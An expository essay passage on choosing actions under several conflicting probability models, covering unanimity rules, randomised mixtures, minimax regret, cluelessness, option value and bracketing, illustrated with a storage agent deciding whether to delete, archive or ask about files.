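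Suppose action A gains 3 if X is true and loses 1 if it's false, while action B gains 3 if X is false and loses 1 if it's true. Doing nothing is worth 0. The models' estimates of *p*, the chance that X is true, range from 0.2 to 0.8. A is worth 4*p* − 1, which is −0.2 when *p* is 0.2. B is worth 3 − 4*p*, which is −0.2 when *p* is 0.8. The unanimity rule therefore rejects both.

Now suppose the agent tosses a fair coin and does A on heads and B on tails. This plan is worth the average of A and B, which is 1 whatever *p* is, so every model prefers it to doing nothing. The coin doesn't have to be fair, since every model would still prefer the plan if the chance of doing A were anywhere between about 8% and 92%.

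Some mixture, meaning a lottery over actions, beats the default under every model exactly when no model in the set makes the default best or tied for best. This general result assumes that the agent has finitely many actions, that all the models score outcomes on the same scale, and that the model set is closed (it includes its own boundary) and convex (it includes every weighted average of its members).

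If a mixture beats the default under some model, at least one action in the mixture must also beat it, because an average can't exceed all the values it averages. So the default is not best under that model.

For the other direction, imagine a game in which an opponent picks a model, the agent picks a mixture, and the agent receives its gain over the default. If the opponent has to pick first, the agent can answer any model with an action that beats the default under it. Because the set is closed, these gains have a smallest value, *v*, which is above 0. The minimax theorem says that the agent can secure the same *v* even if it has to pick first:

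$$\max_{\alpha}\min_{P\in C} E_P[u(\alpha)-u(d)] \;=\; \min_{P\in C}\max_{\alpha} E_P[u(\alpha)-u(d)] = v,$$

where *α* ranges over mixtures. The mixture that secures *v* beats the default under every model. In the example, the opponent's best choice is *p* = 0.5, where A and B are each worth 1, so *v* is 1.

De Oliveira and Lamba (2025), in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*, give this argument for an agent that might hold any belief, and credit the result to Abraham Wald and David Pearce. *Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (2022) points out that the theorem fails without randomisation, as it does here if the agent must choose either A or B without randomising between them.

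The condition also identifies cases where randomizing cannot help. If the storage agent could only delete the files or do nothing, doing nothing would be best under model 2, so no lottery between the two would pass. Asking the owner passed because it was an option beyond these two.

Mixing can even beat waiting. In an example from de Oliveira and Lamba, a firm can bet on one of two technologies now or wait and learn more before betting. The right technology pays 5 and the wrong one pays 3, but waiting multiplies the payoff by a factor *δ*. If *δ* is 0.7, waiting is worth at most 3.5, however much the firm learns. Either bet might pay only 3, so neither is sure to beat waiting. A coin toss between the two bets pays 4 on average whichever technology is right, so it beats waiting under every model whenever *δ* is below 0.8.

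### After the coin lands

Suppose the agent tosses its coin and gets heads, so it now has to do A, which is worth −0.2 under one of its models. If its default is still to do nothing, the unanimity rule requires it to stop. The same happens with B if it gets tails. An agent that foresees this knows it will never act, so the toss is worth nothing. This is another case of dilation. The plan is worth 1 under every model before the toss, but afterwards its value ranges from −0.2 to 2.2 across the models, whichever side came up.

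The remedies for the urn example work here too. The agent can commit itself to the result or make its plan the new default. It could also let a program toss the coin and act on the result before anyone can reconsider.

The question of whether an agent should look for an action that satisfies every model came up in August during EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), an online event about whether anyone can justify preferring one action to another by its total consequences. Elliott Thornley's essay, which won the event's competition, considers a choice between saving 100 people if X is true, saving 100 if X is false, and saving one person for certain. If the models put the chance of X anywhere from below 1% to above 99%, neither gamble beats the certain rescue under every model. But no model ranks the certain rescue best, and a coin toss between the gambles saves 50 people in expectation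 under every model. Thornley concludes that it is wrong to choose an action that no model ranks best, even if the agent can't identify the mixture of actions that beats it.

Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, doubted that an agent should ever have to prefer tossing a coin between two actions to taking a third, when it prefers neither of the two to the third. Clifton called this a kind of dynamic inconsistency, because the agent knows it will lose its preference once the coin lands, whichever way it lands. But Clifton had no better rule to offer, and Thornley replied that avoiding the result would mean giving up one of the essay's premises. One premise is that an agent can expect an action to be better if every model ranks it higher.

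The discussion also considered a repair like the one Bastianello and colleagues use to prevent regret. They add models that combine one expert's updated opinion after one piece of news with another expert's opinion after different news. For the coin, this means adding a model in which X has a chance of 0.2 after heads and 0.8 after tails. Under that model, the coin always selects the wrong action, and the plan is worth −0.2. The repair prevents the agent from approving the plan and later rejecting it, but only by stopping the agent from approving the plan at all. Thornley objected that nothing in the agent's evidence supports such a model, since a fair coin has nothing to do with X.

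Thornley doesn't recommend mixtures. The essay's rule permits any action that is uniquely best under at least one model, and a mixture never is, because its value is an average. An agent following this rule could pick one model and maximise expected value under it. If the storage agent could only delete or do nothing, the rule would let it delete, because model 1 ranks deletion best, even though deletion is worth −20 under model 2. Clifton similarly argues in Aldred and Tremlett's *Results* (2026), the announcement of the winners, that being best under one model is very thin support for an action that may look terrible under another.

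It may also be hard to tell which actions no model ranks best. Thornley suggests comparing an action with slight variants, for example a $5 donation with donations of $4.99 and $5.01. After a commenter pointed out that the three might tie, Thornley conceded that this test doesn't rule out the $5 donation.

### Doing both at half scale

If the payoffs of A and B shrink in proportion to their size, the agent can do each at half scale instead of tossing a coin. One half gains 1.5 and the other loses 0.5, so the total is 1 whether or not X holds. This is acceptable under every model, including the ones that link the coin to X, and no later news about a coin can change that. But the agent must approve the two halves together, because each one alone is unacceptable under some model, as with Elga's two bets.

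Many actions don't scale this way. Suppose the figures for A and B include a set-up cost of 1, so that the right action earns 4 before costs and the wrong one earns nothing. Doing both at half scale earns 2 but incurs both set-up costs, for a total of 0, the same as doing nothing. The coin toss would still earn 1 on average. Splitting does even worse with actions that earn nothing when half done, such as building a bridge.

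The economist Charles Manski has studied such splits in medicine and public policy. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes his argument about a planner who doesn't know which of two treatments is better. Giving everyone treatment A risks one large error, and giving everyone treatment B risks another. Dividing the patients between the two treatments makes both errors, but on a smaller scale.

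Manski's planner minimises the largest regret. The regret of an option under a given model is the gap between its value and that of the best option under the same model. Let *M*_A be the most by which A could beat B under any model, and *M*_B the most by which B could beat A. The planner's best choice and its largest regret are then

$$\text{share given A} = \frac{M_A}{M_A+M_B}, \qquad \text{largest regret} = \frac{M_A M_B}{M_A+M_B}.$$

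In the example, *M*_A and *M*_B are both 2.4, so the planner divides the patients equally and the largest regret is 1.2. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) compares this with a planner who can't split the patients or randomise, whose largest regret is the smaller of *M*_A and *M*_B, here 2.4. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) mentions laws and norms requiring equal treatment of equals, which can prevent a planner from splitting similar patients between treatments.

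A single coin toss for the whole group has the same average regret as an equal split, but its regret varies more. When *p* is 0.8, the split always has a regret of 1.2, while the toss has a regret of either 0 or 2.4. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) shows that a planner who averages the square of regret should therefore prefer the split. The average square here is 1.44 for the split and 2.88 for the toss.

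Combining actions satisfies every model only if the actions don't all fail together, so a split that minimises regret may still fail the unanimity rule. In the example, A does badly only when B does well, but Manski's planner may know only that each treatment is worth between −0.2 and 2.2, so both could be worth −0.2 at once. The regret formula still gives an equal split, but under the most pessimistic model every split loses 0.2 and doing nothing is best.

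Splitting can also produce information. Manski proposes that when new patients arrive each year, the planner divide each year's group this way, observe the results, and recalculate the shares for the next group. Because chance decides who gets which treatment, each group also serves as a randomised trial. In the example, if the first group's results reveal whether X holds, all later patients can have the treatment that gains 3. The method depends on the results arriving before the planner has treated most of the patients.

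### How one more model can end agreement

In the original file example, two models agreed that archiving, asking and waiting were all better than doing nothing. In a third model, the chance that the files are unused is 0.3, and archiving files still in use loses 15 instead of 2, perhaps because some program stops when it can't find them. Archiving is then worth 0.3 × 8 − 0.7 × 15 = −8.1, while asking is still worth 2. A fourth model matches model 2 except that asking has a 2% chance of alerting the owner to the investigation, for a loss of 200.

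| Option | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 5 | −20 | −25 | −20 |
| Archive | 7 | 2 | −8.1 | 2 |
| Ask the owner | 8 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Wait a month | 7 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Waiting is now the only option that passes. If the disk is nearly full and the agent can't wait, neither archiving nor asking is acceptable, and neither is any lottery between them. The lottery would have to select asking more than 80% of the time to pass under model 3, but less than 67% of the time to pass under model 4.

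The minimax condition covers averages of the four models as well as each model alone. If model 3 gets a quarter of the weight and model 4 the rest, asking is worth −0.25 and archiving about −0.5, so doing nothing is best. The agent may therefore find no acceptable mixture, even though archiving or asking beats doing nothing under each individual model.

A tiny difference in the loss can change whether archiving passes the unanimity rule. With a 0.3 chance that the files are unused, archiving is worth 0.02 if the loss is 3.4 and −0.05 if the loss is 3.5, so it passes in the first case and fails in the second. Few people could estimate the loss that precisely.

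Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026) argues that this is implausible. Suppose an action is worth somewhere between just below 0 and 1,000,000, depending on the model. The rule doesn't favour it over doing nothing, no matter how many models place its value near the top of the range. Yet trivial evidence that raises the bottom of the range just above 0 would make the rule favour the action. The agent's evidence may also be too vague to determine which models belong in the set, so the decision can depend on an arbitrary choice of which to include.

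One commenter replied that the set gives no reason to call any of its models an outlier, because each is an acceptable way to represent the evidence, and a model less plausible than the others shouldn't have been included. Vinding answered that a vague boundary suggests plausibility comes in degrees. Vinding's worry seems more pressing for an agent whose designer has to list its models, because the designer will have to leave some out and may have no good reason for stopping at one instead of the next.

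### What makes agreement likelier

An action is more likely to be acceptable under every model when its possible loss is small compared with its possible gain. Asking, for example, risks a loss of 1 for a gain of 9. Making an action smaller doesn't help by itself, because it shrinks the gain and the loss together. Deleting one file out of 100 is worth 0.05 under model 1 and −0.2 under model 2, so it is still unacceptable under model 2.

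A small trial may pass because of what it reveals. Suppose either all 100 files are unused or all are in use, and deleting one would show which. The agent would then gain 10 in the first case and lose 0.4 in the second, so the trial is worth 8.96 under model 1 and 3.76 under model 2. The trial has these values only if one file is evidence about the others.

It also helps if the models agree on what the action does. If they differ only on how likely the files are to be unused, the agent needs to check only the most pessimistic estimate. At an estimate of 0.3, archiving would still be worth 1 if the loss were 2. Archiving failed under Model 3 because that model also differed on what archiving does. The agent can often resolve such a difference by testing the action in a sandbox.

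Narrowing the set of models also makes agreement more likely, but the agent needs evidence to narrow it. If an action had an independent 90% chance of being acceptable under each of 20 models, it would be acceptable under all 20 only about 12% of the time. Models that share data and assumptions will agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the action is safe. A designer can produce agreement on almost any action by excluding the models that count against it.

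### Accepting a small loss

One way to relax the rule is to approve an action if it could gain a lot under some models and loses no more than a fixed amount under any. With a limit of 1, asking passes again in the table because it loses exactly 1 under model 4. Archiving still fails. The relaxed rule would also let the doctor try a small dose of the drug.

An agent that accepts a limited expected loss under each model can no longer guarantee that its action is harmless under all of them. The actual loss can exceed the limit, because the limit applies to expected value. An expected loss of 1 could be a one in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000. Losses also add up, so 100 such actions could lose 100 under the same model. A limit on the total loss under each model would be safer than a limit on each action. The agent should also measure every loss from its original default. If each accepted option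 became the new default, a series of small steps could lead to something it would have rejected at the start.

### Minimising the largest regret

An agent that minimises its largest regret doesn't need a default or weights for the models, but it may accept losses that the unanimity rule forbids. Suppose the storage agent can delete any share of the files. Leaving them all has a regret of 5 under model 1, and deleting them all has a regret of 20 under model 2. The agent minimises its largest regret by deleting a fifth of the files, which makes the regret 4 under both models. But if model 2 is right, this loses 4 compared with leaving the files alone.

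Regret also depends on which other options are available. Let three models value option A at 1, 1 and −4, option B at −2, 3 and −2, and option C at 0 throughout. If only A and B are available, the largest regret is 2 for A and 3 for B, so the agent picks A. Adding C raises A's largest regret to 4, while B and C each have a largest regret of 3, so A drops from first place to last. Comparing the options in pairs doesn't solve the problem, because A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. This cycle exposes the agent to the money pump that inertia was supposed to prevent. Clifton, who suggested developing a pairwise rule of this kind, noted in Aldred and Tremlett's announcement that it produces cycles, but wasn't sure that a graded ranking has to avoid them.

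Vinding tentatively explores another rule, which compares the midpoints of the options' ranges of expected value. A judge objected that an unrelated event can change which option wins. In Vinding's example, four models value one action at 1, −1, −1 and −1 and another at 0, 0, 0 and −2. The midpoints are 0 and −1, so the first action wins. If something the agent can't affect adds −1, −1, 1 and 1 to both, the midpoints become −1 and 0 and the second action wins, although the difference between the actions is unchanged under every model. Vinding thinks this might be a reasonable result, since the event changes the range of total outcomes the agent faces. The result would be awkward for the storage agent, whose decision about the files could change because of a lawsuit in another department.

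### Dropping or grouping models

The agent could also drop its least plausible models before requiring the rest to agree. Dropping model 3 would let it archive the files. To choose which models to drop, the agent needs to rank them by plausibility, and a bare set doesn't provide a ranking. Cohen and Hutter's agent has one because it gives every model a probability.

An agent that drops unlikely models loses protection against unlikely disasters. Suppose archiving is worth 7 under every model except one, which has 1% of the weight and predicts a loss of 1,000. An agent that drops this model will archive the files. An agent that averages all its models won't, because the average is about −3. Trimming can therefore make an agent less cautious than ordinary expected value would, even though the rule is intended to protect against error. The decision theorist Brian Hill has proposed making the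 set of models depend on the stakes, so that more important decisions have to satisfy more models. The storage agent might then move a file it can restore if its most plausible models support the move, but delete a file only if nearly all its models support deletion. This avoids the worst cases if the agent can judge the stakes correctly, but it may have discarded the only model that shows how high they are.

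Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, study rules that sort the models into groups and treat one option as at least as good as another if every model in any one group agrees. If models 1 and 2 form a group, their agreement is enough for archiving to pass, whatever model 3 predicts. In the extreme case, every model is its own group and a single favourable model is enough. Such a rule can compare any two options, but its preferences may form cycles. The unanimity rule avoids cycles but may be unable to compare some options, and rules in between may have both faults. The outcome also depends on the grouping, so whoever assigns the models to groups has much the same power as somebody who sets the default.

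### Choosing among the actions that pass

Sometimes several intermediate actions beat the default under every model. The agent should then apply maximality first. If the set contains only the first three models in the table, asking is the only action left.

The models may still rank the remaining options differently. If the chance of alerting the owner is 1% instead of 2%, asking is worth 1 under model 4, so both asking and waiting pass. Asking is better by 1 under the first three models, and waiting is better by 1 under the fourth. The worst-case and regret rules can't separate them, because both options have a lowest value of 1 and a largest regret of 1. Averaging favours asking if model 4 has less than half the weight, and waiting if it has more.

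Averaging is less risky here than on its own because the agent has already removed every action that is worse than the default under at least one model. Even badly chosen weights can't lead it to such an action. If it has no basis for choosing weights, it can consider the order in which to try the options. For example, it could wait for a while before asking a question, because it can still ask later but can't take a question back.

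## Whether keeping options open is robust when most consequences are unforeseen

Nobody could list every possible consequence of archiving the storage agent's files, but the company cares about only a small share of them. Models are much less likely to agree on a choice when somebody judges it by all its effects, on everyone, for as long as they last. Most of those effects are unforeseen, and it is easy to construct a plausible model in which a well-meant action does more harm than good.

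Mogensen compares two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on a special experience for one critically ill child. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets and, by one estimate, saves the life of a child under five for about $4,500. The nets look far better on their direct effects, but their indirect effects are uncertain. Saving children may increase the population, or may reduce it because parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer. A larger population may damage the environment or produce more inventions. Any of these changes could slightly alter the chance of human extinction. If the future could be long and populous enough, even a tiny change in that chance would matter more than the lives the nets save. If one plausible model favours Make-A-Wish as a result, maximality permits a donation to either charity.

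Philosophers call this problem cluelessness, and distinguish a simple form from a complex one. Mogensen retells a story in which Johann Kühberger, as a boy, saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. Kühberger's cluelessness was simple because he had no more reason to expect the boy to become a tyrant than a great benefactor, and so those possibilities gave him no reason to hold back. In the complex form, which Hilary Greaves described in 2016, there are reasons to expect good long-run effects and reasons to expect bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them. One source of complex cluelessness is unawareness, where the agent hasn't thought of some possible outcomes, or has thought of them only in vague outline.

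### The case for research, saving and avoiding lock-in

Someone who accepts all this might still expect the intermediate defaults to remain sound. At the scale of a civilisation, waiting means saving resources, probing means doing research, and acting reversibly means avoiding lock-in, a state that nobody can later change, such as extinction or a permanent dictatorship.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that effects on the far future matter most in today's most important decisions. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that no direct attempt to improve the far future currently has a higher expected value than the best near-term charity. Society could still do best by funding further study if the study would probably reveal an attempt that does, and if later governments or philanthropists would use the results. It could also put money into a fund that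 pays out only when a good enough opportunity appears. Someone who objects that we can't influence the far future must therefore show both that no present option has much effect on it and that nobody will ever find one that does.

This is the reasoning behind quasi-option value, except that somebody else will make the later choice. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that a future government might misuse the fund, but they calculate that even a 90% chance of misuse over a century is only about 2% a year, which investment returns could exceed. They mention that Benjamin Franklin invested £1,000 each for Boston and Philadelphia in 1790. By 1990 Boston's share had grown to almost $5 million and Philadelphia's to $2.3 million.

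The comparison assumes that misuse only wastes the money. At 3% a year, a fund grows about 19-fold in a century. If a given sum can do as much good then as now, a fund with a 10% chance of being used well does about 1.9 times as much good, on average, as spending the money today. But growth also multiplies any harm. If misused money does harm equal to just over 5% of the good it could have done, spending today is better, and at just over 11% the fund does more harm than good on average.

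Bostrom gave similar advice in a 2014 talk, *crucial considerations*, named after ideas that would overturn a plan if the planner thought of them. He imagines a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list that saves everybody time. The list's main long-run effect might be to speed up AI development slightly, before people know how to make AI safe, in which case the list could have made the world worse in expectation.

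Bostrom suggests avoiding hasty action, especially if it is irrevocable, and funding more analysis to find the missing considerations. He also recommends building civilisation's capacity to deliberate wisely, focusing more on how people are inclined to use their powers than on the powers themselves. He calls something along these lines "robustly desirable", but adds that a further crucial consideration could show that it was a mistake.

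Greaves and MacAskill don't think unawareness requires a new decision theory. An agent can add a catch-all possibility to its model, covering everything it hasn't thought of, and estimate that possibility's value as it would any other. Their example is a would-be longtermist in the Middle Ages, who might have supported spreading Christianity by force because the benefits of science hadn't occurred to anyone. Such a person lacked important ideas but could still choose rationally from what they had, just as people who lack important facts can.

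### Two ways for a robust plan to fail

In 2025 Anthony DiGiovanni argued that none of these strategies is robust to unawareness. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026), an essay that rejects the argument, sets it out in three premises:

1. To prefer action A to action B for its total consequences, a person needs grounds for expecting that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
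2. If the person's understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, no such grounds exist, and the two actions are incomparable.
3. Our understanding of every pair of actions is that coarse.

It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any action to another because of its total consequences. DiGiovanni's test for a better action is the unanimity rule applied to a very large set of models, which includes every plausible way of assigning precise values to outcomes that people can only roughly describe.

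On this view, a catch-all doesn't solve the problem because nobody knows what value to give it. DiGiovanni argues that assuming the unknown effects of two actions are equal is only one guess among many, with no special claim to be right. If somebody discovers a new drawback to one action, that is some evidence about what else remains undiscovered, and its strength depends on how likely people were to notice drawbacks rather than benefits. People tend to find the considerations that interest them or that their friends discuss, so the known considerations may be a sample biased in an unknown direction.

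He separates two conditions that a plan has to meet once unforeseen effects are taken into account. A plan has outcome robustness if achieving its immediate aim would make the world better, and implementation robustness if carrying it out would advance that aim. When the aim is to keep options open, outcome robustness means that having more options leads to better outcomes, and implementation robustness means that this particular plan adds options.

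A plan can push mostly in the right direction and still fail. In an example of DiGiovanni's, an intervention moves 10 percentage points of probability from a middling future to a good one, and 1 point from the middling future to a bad one. Let *G*, *M* and *B* be the values of the three futures. The intervention changes expected value by

$$0.10\,(G-M) - 0.01\,(M-B).$$

If the good future is 10 better than the middling one and the bad future is 10 worse, the intervention changes expected value by +0.9. If the good future is only 1 better and the bad future is 20 worse, the change is −0.1. The ranking of the futures and the intervention's effect on their probabilities are the same in both models, but the unanimity rule rejects the intervention because the second model gives a negative change.

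### How saving and research could backfire

DiGiovanni uses "capacity-building" to describe strategies that put future people with one's own values in a better position to act. Some of these strategies, such as recruiting for a movement or seeking influence over governments, leave a large footprint and can attract unwanted attention to an issue or provoke rivals. Saving money and doing research and sharing it selectively leave a small footprint, so they are harder to criticize.

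DiGiovanni grants that such quiet preparation could help people find or carry out better plans later, but thinks its side effects could still outweigh this benefit. If a person sets money aside for future opportunities, others may copy them and save money they would otherwise have spent on something urgent and extremely valuable. Or a person may spend their free time thinking about which interventions are robust instead of reading about virtue ethics. This changes which ideas come to mind later and may lead them to attempt something worse. He expects readers to find these examples fussy, but attributes that reaction to a habit of giving intended effects more weight than unintended ones.

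Good's theorem doesn't rule out the second example, because a person's later self, or a later generation, will choose with different models and perhaps different values. Learning can therefore look harmful to the person deciding whether to begin.

The examples show that saving and research could do harm, but they give no reason to think that the harm is likely or large. A person using a single probability model could reasonably treat the possible harms as small compared with a substantial benefit. Under the unanimity rule, though, one plausible model in which the harms exceed the benefit is enough to prevent agreement. The dispute is therefore about whether such a model belongs in the set. Greaves and MacAskill think that no reasonable set contains a model in which work on AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. They admit that this is less clear than the claim that 0.001 would be unreasonable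 as a single best estimate.

### Trusting successors with the options

Keeping options open for somebody else is useful only if they will choose well. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* applies this point to the idea that humanity should survive first and decide later what kind of future to pursue. The worst futures are probably ones where cruel or indifferent agents are in control, or where nobody can coordinate well enough to change course. People who would use the option wisely live mostly in futures that are already going well.

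Suppose careful and careless successors are equally likely, and each will have to decide whether to settle space. Not settling is worth 0. For careful successors, settling would be worth +10 or −10 with equal chances. They would find out which before deciding and settle only if it was +10, so their average outcome is +5. Careless successors would settle whatever they learned, for +10 or −30 with equal chances, which averages −10. The expected value of the future is therefore −2.5. If careful successors couldn't decline to settle, it would be −5, so the option to decline adds 2.5, but it doesn't prevent the −30 outcome.

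Some critics of longtermism take this further, arguing that if we can't tell whether our descendants' survival will do more good than harm, we also can't tell whether it is good to make them richer or better informed. The same doubt affects attempts to prevent a bad lock-in without changing the chance of extinction, because almost any large intervention will change that chance somewhat. Greaves and MacAskill recommend work on AI safety and policy even to people who expect the future to be bad, because that work could improve a civilisation that will exist either way. This answers the doubt only if the work's effects on survival are small enough to ignore.

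Option value is still worth something. The essay on option value quotes Lukas Gloor, who thinks that careful successors would still have some bad outcomes to prevent and would know more than we do. The essay recommends more effort to improve the future that survivors would inherit, and denies that anyone should consider increasing the risk of extinction. One commenter adds that the argument works best when the person who keeps the options open will also use them, though even then that person could become selfish or lose their ideals. The storage agent is in this better position when it archives files that it or the owner may want next month.

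### Whether a best guess is good enough

DiGiovanni's conclusion depends on sometimes refusing to settle on a single probability. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, thinks people should always settle on one, and explains the sense of cluelessness differently. A credence, or degree of belief, is fragile if further thought would probably change it, and resilient if it wouldn't. In simple cluelessness, the credence is resilient, because no amount of study will reveal which trivial hand movement prevents a hurricane. In complex cluelessness, it is fragile. Someone about to spend a week studying whether economic growth in poor countries is good for the long-term future would expect their estimate to change, even if they remained very uncertain.

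On Lewis's account, cluelessness is a reason to investigate. Lewis thinks it would be a mistake to calculate a charity's immediate effects in great detail and spend only a few minutes on the much larger effects that follow. But Lewis thinks someone who had to donate immediately should go with their best guess. Lewis guesses that bed nets are better than granting wishes in the long run, and no other evidence outweighs that guess. If further study proved hopeless, Lewis would be roughly indifferent to the unknown effects, as in simple cluelessness.

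Lewis also objects to model sets because a single model can block a comparison by ranking the options differently, even though people usually have some sense of which models are more plausible. Some models also change very little even when the evidence is strong. If a coin has an unknown bias and the model set covers every starting opinion about it, one model might be equivalent to having already seen a million tails. After 100 heads in a row, that model still puts the chance of another head at about 1 in 10,000, so the set's range of probabilities has barely narrowed. A designer could exclude such models, but Lewis considers it arbitrary to do so merely because the available evidence won't change them. Evidence about the long-run effects of population growth will be far weaker than 100 coin tosses, so if a set includes models that are even mildly resistant to evidence, its models may never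 agree.

Forecasting provides a partial test. In December 2017 a forecasting site asked whether any EU country besides the UK would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019. Lewis knew little about the politics of the 27 countries and answered 10% without research. No country did, so Lewis got a Brier score of 0.02, where 0 is perfect and an answer of 50% would have scored 0.5. Across the same set of many questions, Lewis averaged about 0.23 and the median forecaster about 0.32, both better than chance. An agent that refused to bet until every plausible model agreed would have passed up good bets.

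This is good evidence that quick guesses about complicated events can be informative. It is much weaker evidence about the total consequences of an action, because nobody has ever checked a forecast of those against the outcome. Lewis acknowledges this but argues that the two tasks differ in degree, since both involve long chains of doubtful inferences. DiGiovanni thinks they differ more than that, because political forecasts concern familiar kinds of people and institutions over a few years, whereas the total value of the future may depend on things like other civilisations or minds unlike ours. He makes the same reply to the suggestion that strategies such as promoting peace and reflection would have served an altruist well in 1800, since that record covers only two centuries on one planet.

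The case for imprecision also lacks hard evidence. Mogensen relies largely on intuition, and admits it is impossible to prove that a reasonable person's set of models must include one favouring Make-A-Wish.

*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* also defends best guesses, but relies less on track records. It distinguishes difficult questions, which further inquiry might settle, from strong cluelessness, which implies that no realistic inquiry could justify an answer. It argues that a number can be the right one for the evidence even if nobody has a reliable way to find it. It also treats DiGiovanni's conclusion as a reason to doubt his premises. If someone gives each of his three premises an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only about 51%. Since starting a nuclear war seems clearly bad in expectation, the essay concludes that it is more likely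 that a premise is false.

A critic in the comments imagines an equally thoughtful person who judges that nuclear war would be good in the long run, because the survivors might be more peaceful or aliens with better values might replace humanity. The critic asks why we should trust one judgment over the other. People can trust their belief that jumping off a cliff is fatal, the critic argues, because those who believed otherwise died out, but beliefs about the whole future have never undergone such selection. The essay's author replies that sceptics can ask the same question about induction or any moral view, and that we have to judge which particular claims are more credible. This reply justifies keeping a belief that already has good grounds, but it doesn't supply grounds for deciding a close comparison, such as whether to save money or spend it on research.

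The essay offers one general source of such grounds, which it calls value correlation, meaning that actions with good visible effects are more likely than not to have good long-run effects, though there are many exceptions. The critic accepts this only as one consideration among many, noting that saving a human life may also lead to more suffering among farmed animals.

### Setting aside effects nobody can assess

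Another reply to DiGiovanni is to accept that some effects are impossible to weigh and leave them out of the decision. Sylvester Kollin and colleagues developed this idea in 2025 and called it bracketing. Suppose a donation will save a life, and the donor has no idea whether its other effects are good or bad overall. Under bracketing, the donor should donate, because saving the life is a reason to do so and the other effects give no reason either way. This doesn't assume that the other effects add up to zero.

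The fallibilist essay takes a similar view of effects that are entirely unknown. In an example it borrows from the philosopher Caspar Hare, a person can't rank a holiday in the Alps against one at the beach, even with $20 added to either. The tickets are in two closed bags, one of which also contains $20, and the person doesn't know which ticket is in which bag. It seems right to take the bag with the $20, although the person knows that they won't prefer either once both bags are open. An option can therefore be the better choice now even if a better-informed person couldn't rank it against the alternative.

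Hare's example works partly because each ticket is equally likely to be in either bag. That makes it closer to simple cluelessness than to a case where the donor sees conflicting reasons and doesn't know how to weigh them. The essay distinguishes the two and treats such conflicts as matters for judgment.

DiGiovanni's main objection to bracketing is that the answer depends on how one divides up the effects. Suppose the donation has three:

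| Effect | Lowest value across the models | Highest value across the models |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved soon | +1 | +5 |
| One identified long-run harm | −5 | −1 |
| Everything else | −100 | +100 |

A donor who sets aside everything except the lives saved should donate, but one who sets aside everything except the identified harm shouldn't. Considering both effects gives no answer if the models vary independently on them, because the total then ranges from −4 to +4. Bracketing therefore needs a reason to keep one effect rather than the other. One reason could be that the lives are saved sooner or are easier to observe, but people who want to count all consequences equally can't easily accept it.

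DiGiovanni also doubts that a reason obtained this way has the same moral force as an ordinary one, because the donor still cares about the effects they set aside and hasn't learned that the donation will do good overall. He isn't highly confident in this reply and has some sympathy with bracketing. If bracketing works, he thinks it favours improving welfare in the near term, which would give little support to saving for the distant future.

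### How far ahead consequences count

DiGiovanni thinks people can choose a present for an old friend or treat a headache despite unawareness. They can't foresee all the effects of those choices either, but few of the unforeseen ones influence whether the friend likes the present or the headache goes away. His argument applies to the goal of making things better for everyone, forever, and is much weaker for nearer, more limited goals.

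An action beats doing nothing under every model if its foreseen effects are worth at least *g* under each one, its unforeseen effects could lower its value by at most *k* under any of them, and *g* > *k*. Archiving the files is worth at least 2 under the original two models, so it still beats doing nothing if the company cares only about the next year and unforeseen problems could reduce the expected value by no more than 1. If the company had to count every effect on everyone who will ever live, nobody could justify setting *k* at 1 or any other small number.

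One way to keep *k* small is to give later effects less weight. At a discount rate of 1% a year, an effect 1,000 years from now counts for about 1/21,000 as much as the same effect today. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that even a modest discount on later people's welfare would defeat their argument for strong longtermism. But they report that moral philosophers almost universally reject such discounting, since it makes suffering matter less merely because it happens later.

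An agent's role can also limit its goal. The storage agent works for a company, and nobody has asked it to improve the distant future. Bostrom similarly suggests giving more weight to nearer, more manageable objectives when one despairs of finding a stable answer about the whole future. DiGiovanni points to integrity and care for loved ones, which people valued before they tried to add up all consequences. He thinks separating those values from impartial concern for everyone is less arbitrary than separating one group of consequences from another.

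A limited goal settles what the agent should count, but the effects it excludes can still do harm. If the company ignores everything after the first year, it may approve an archive that leaks customers' data in the second. Even within the first year, the bound on unforeseen problems is an estimate, and the agent's best evidence for it is how often similar archives have caused trouble. A storage agent can usually find that evidence, but nobody has a record of how civilisations turned out after they saved their resources and kept their options open.
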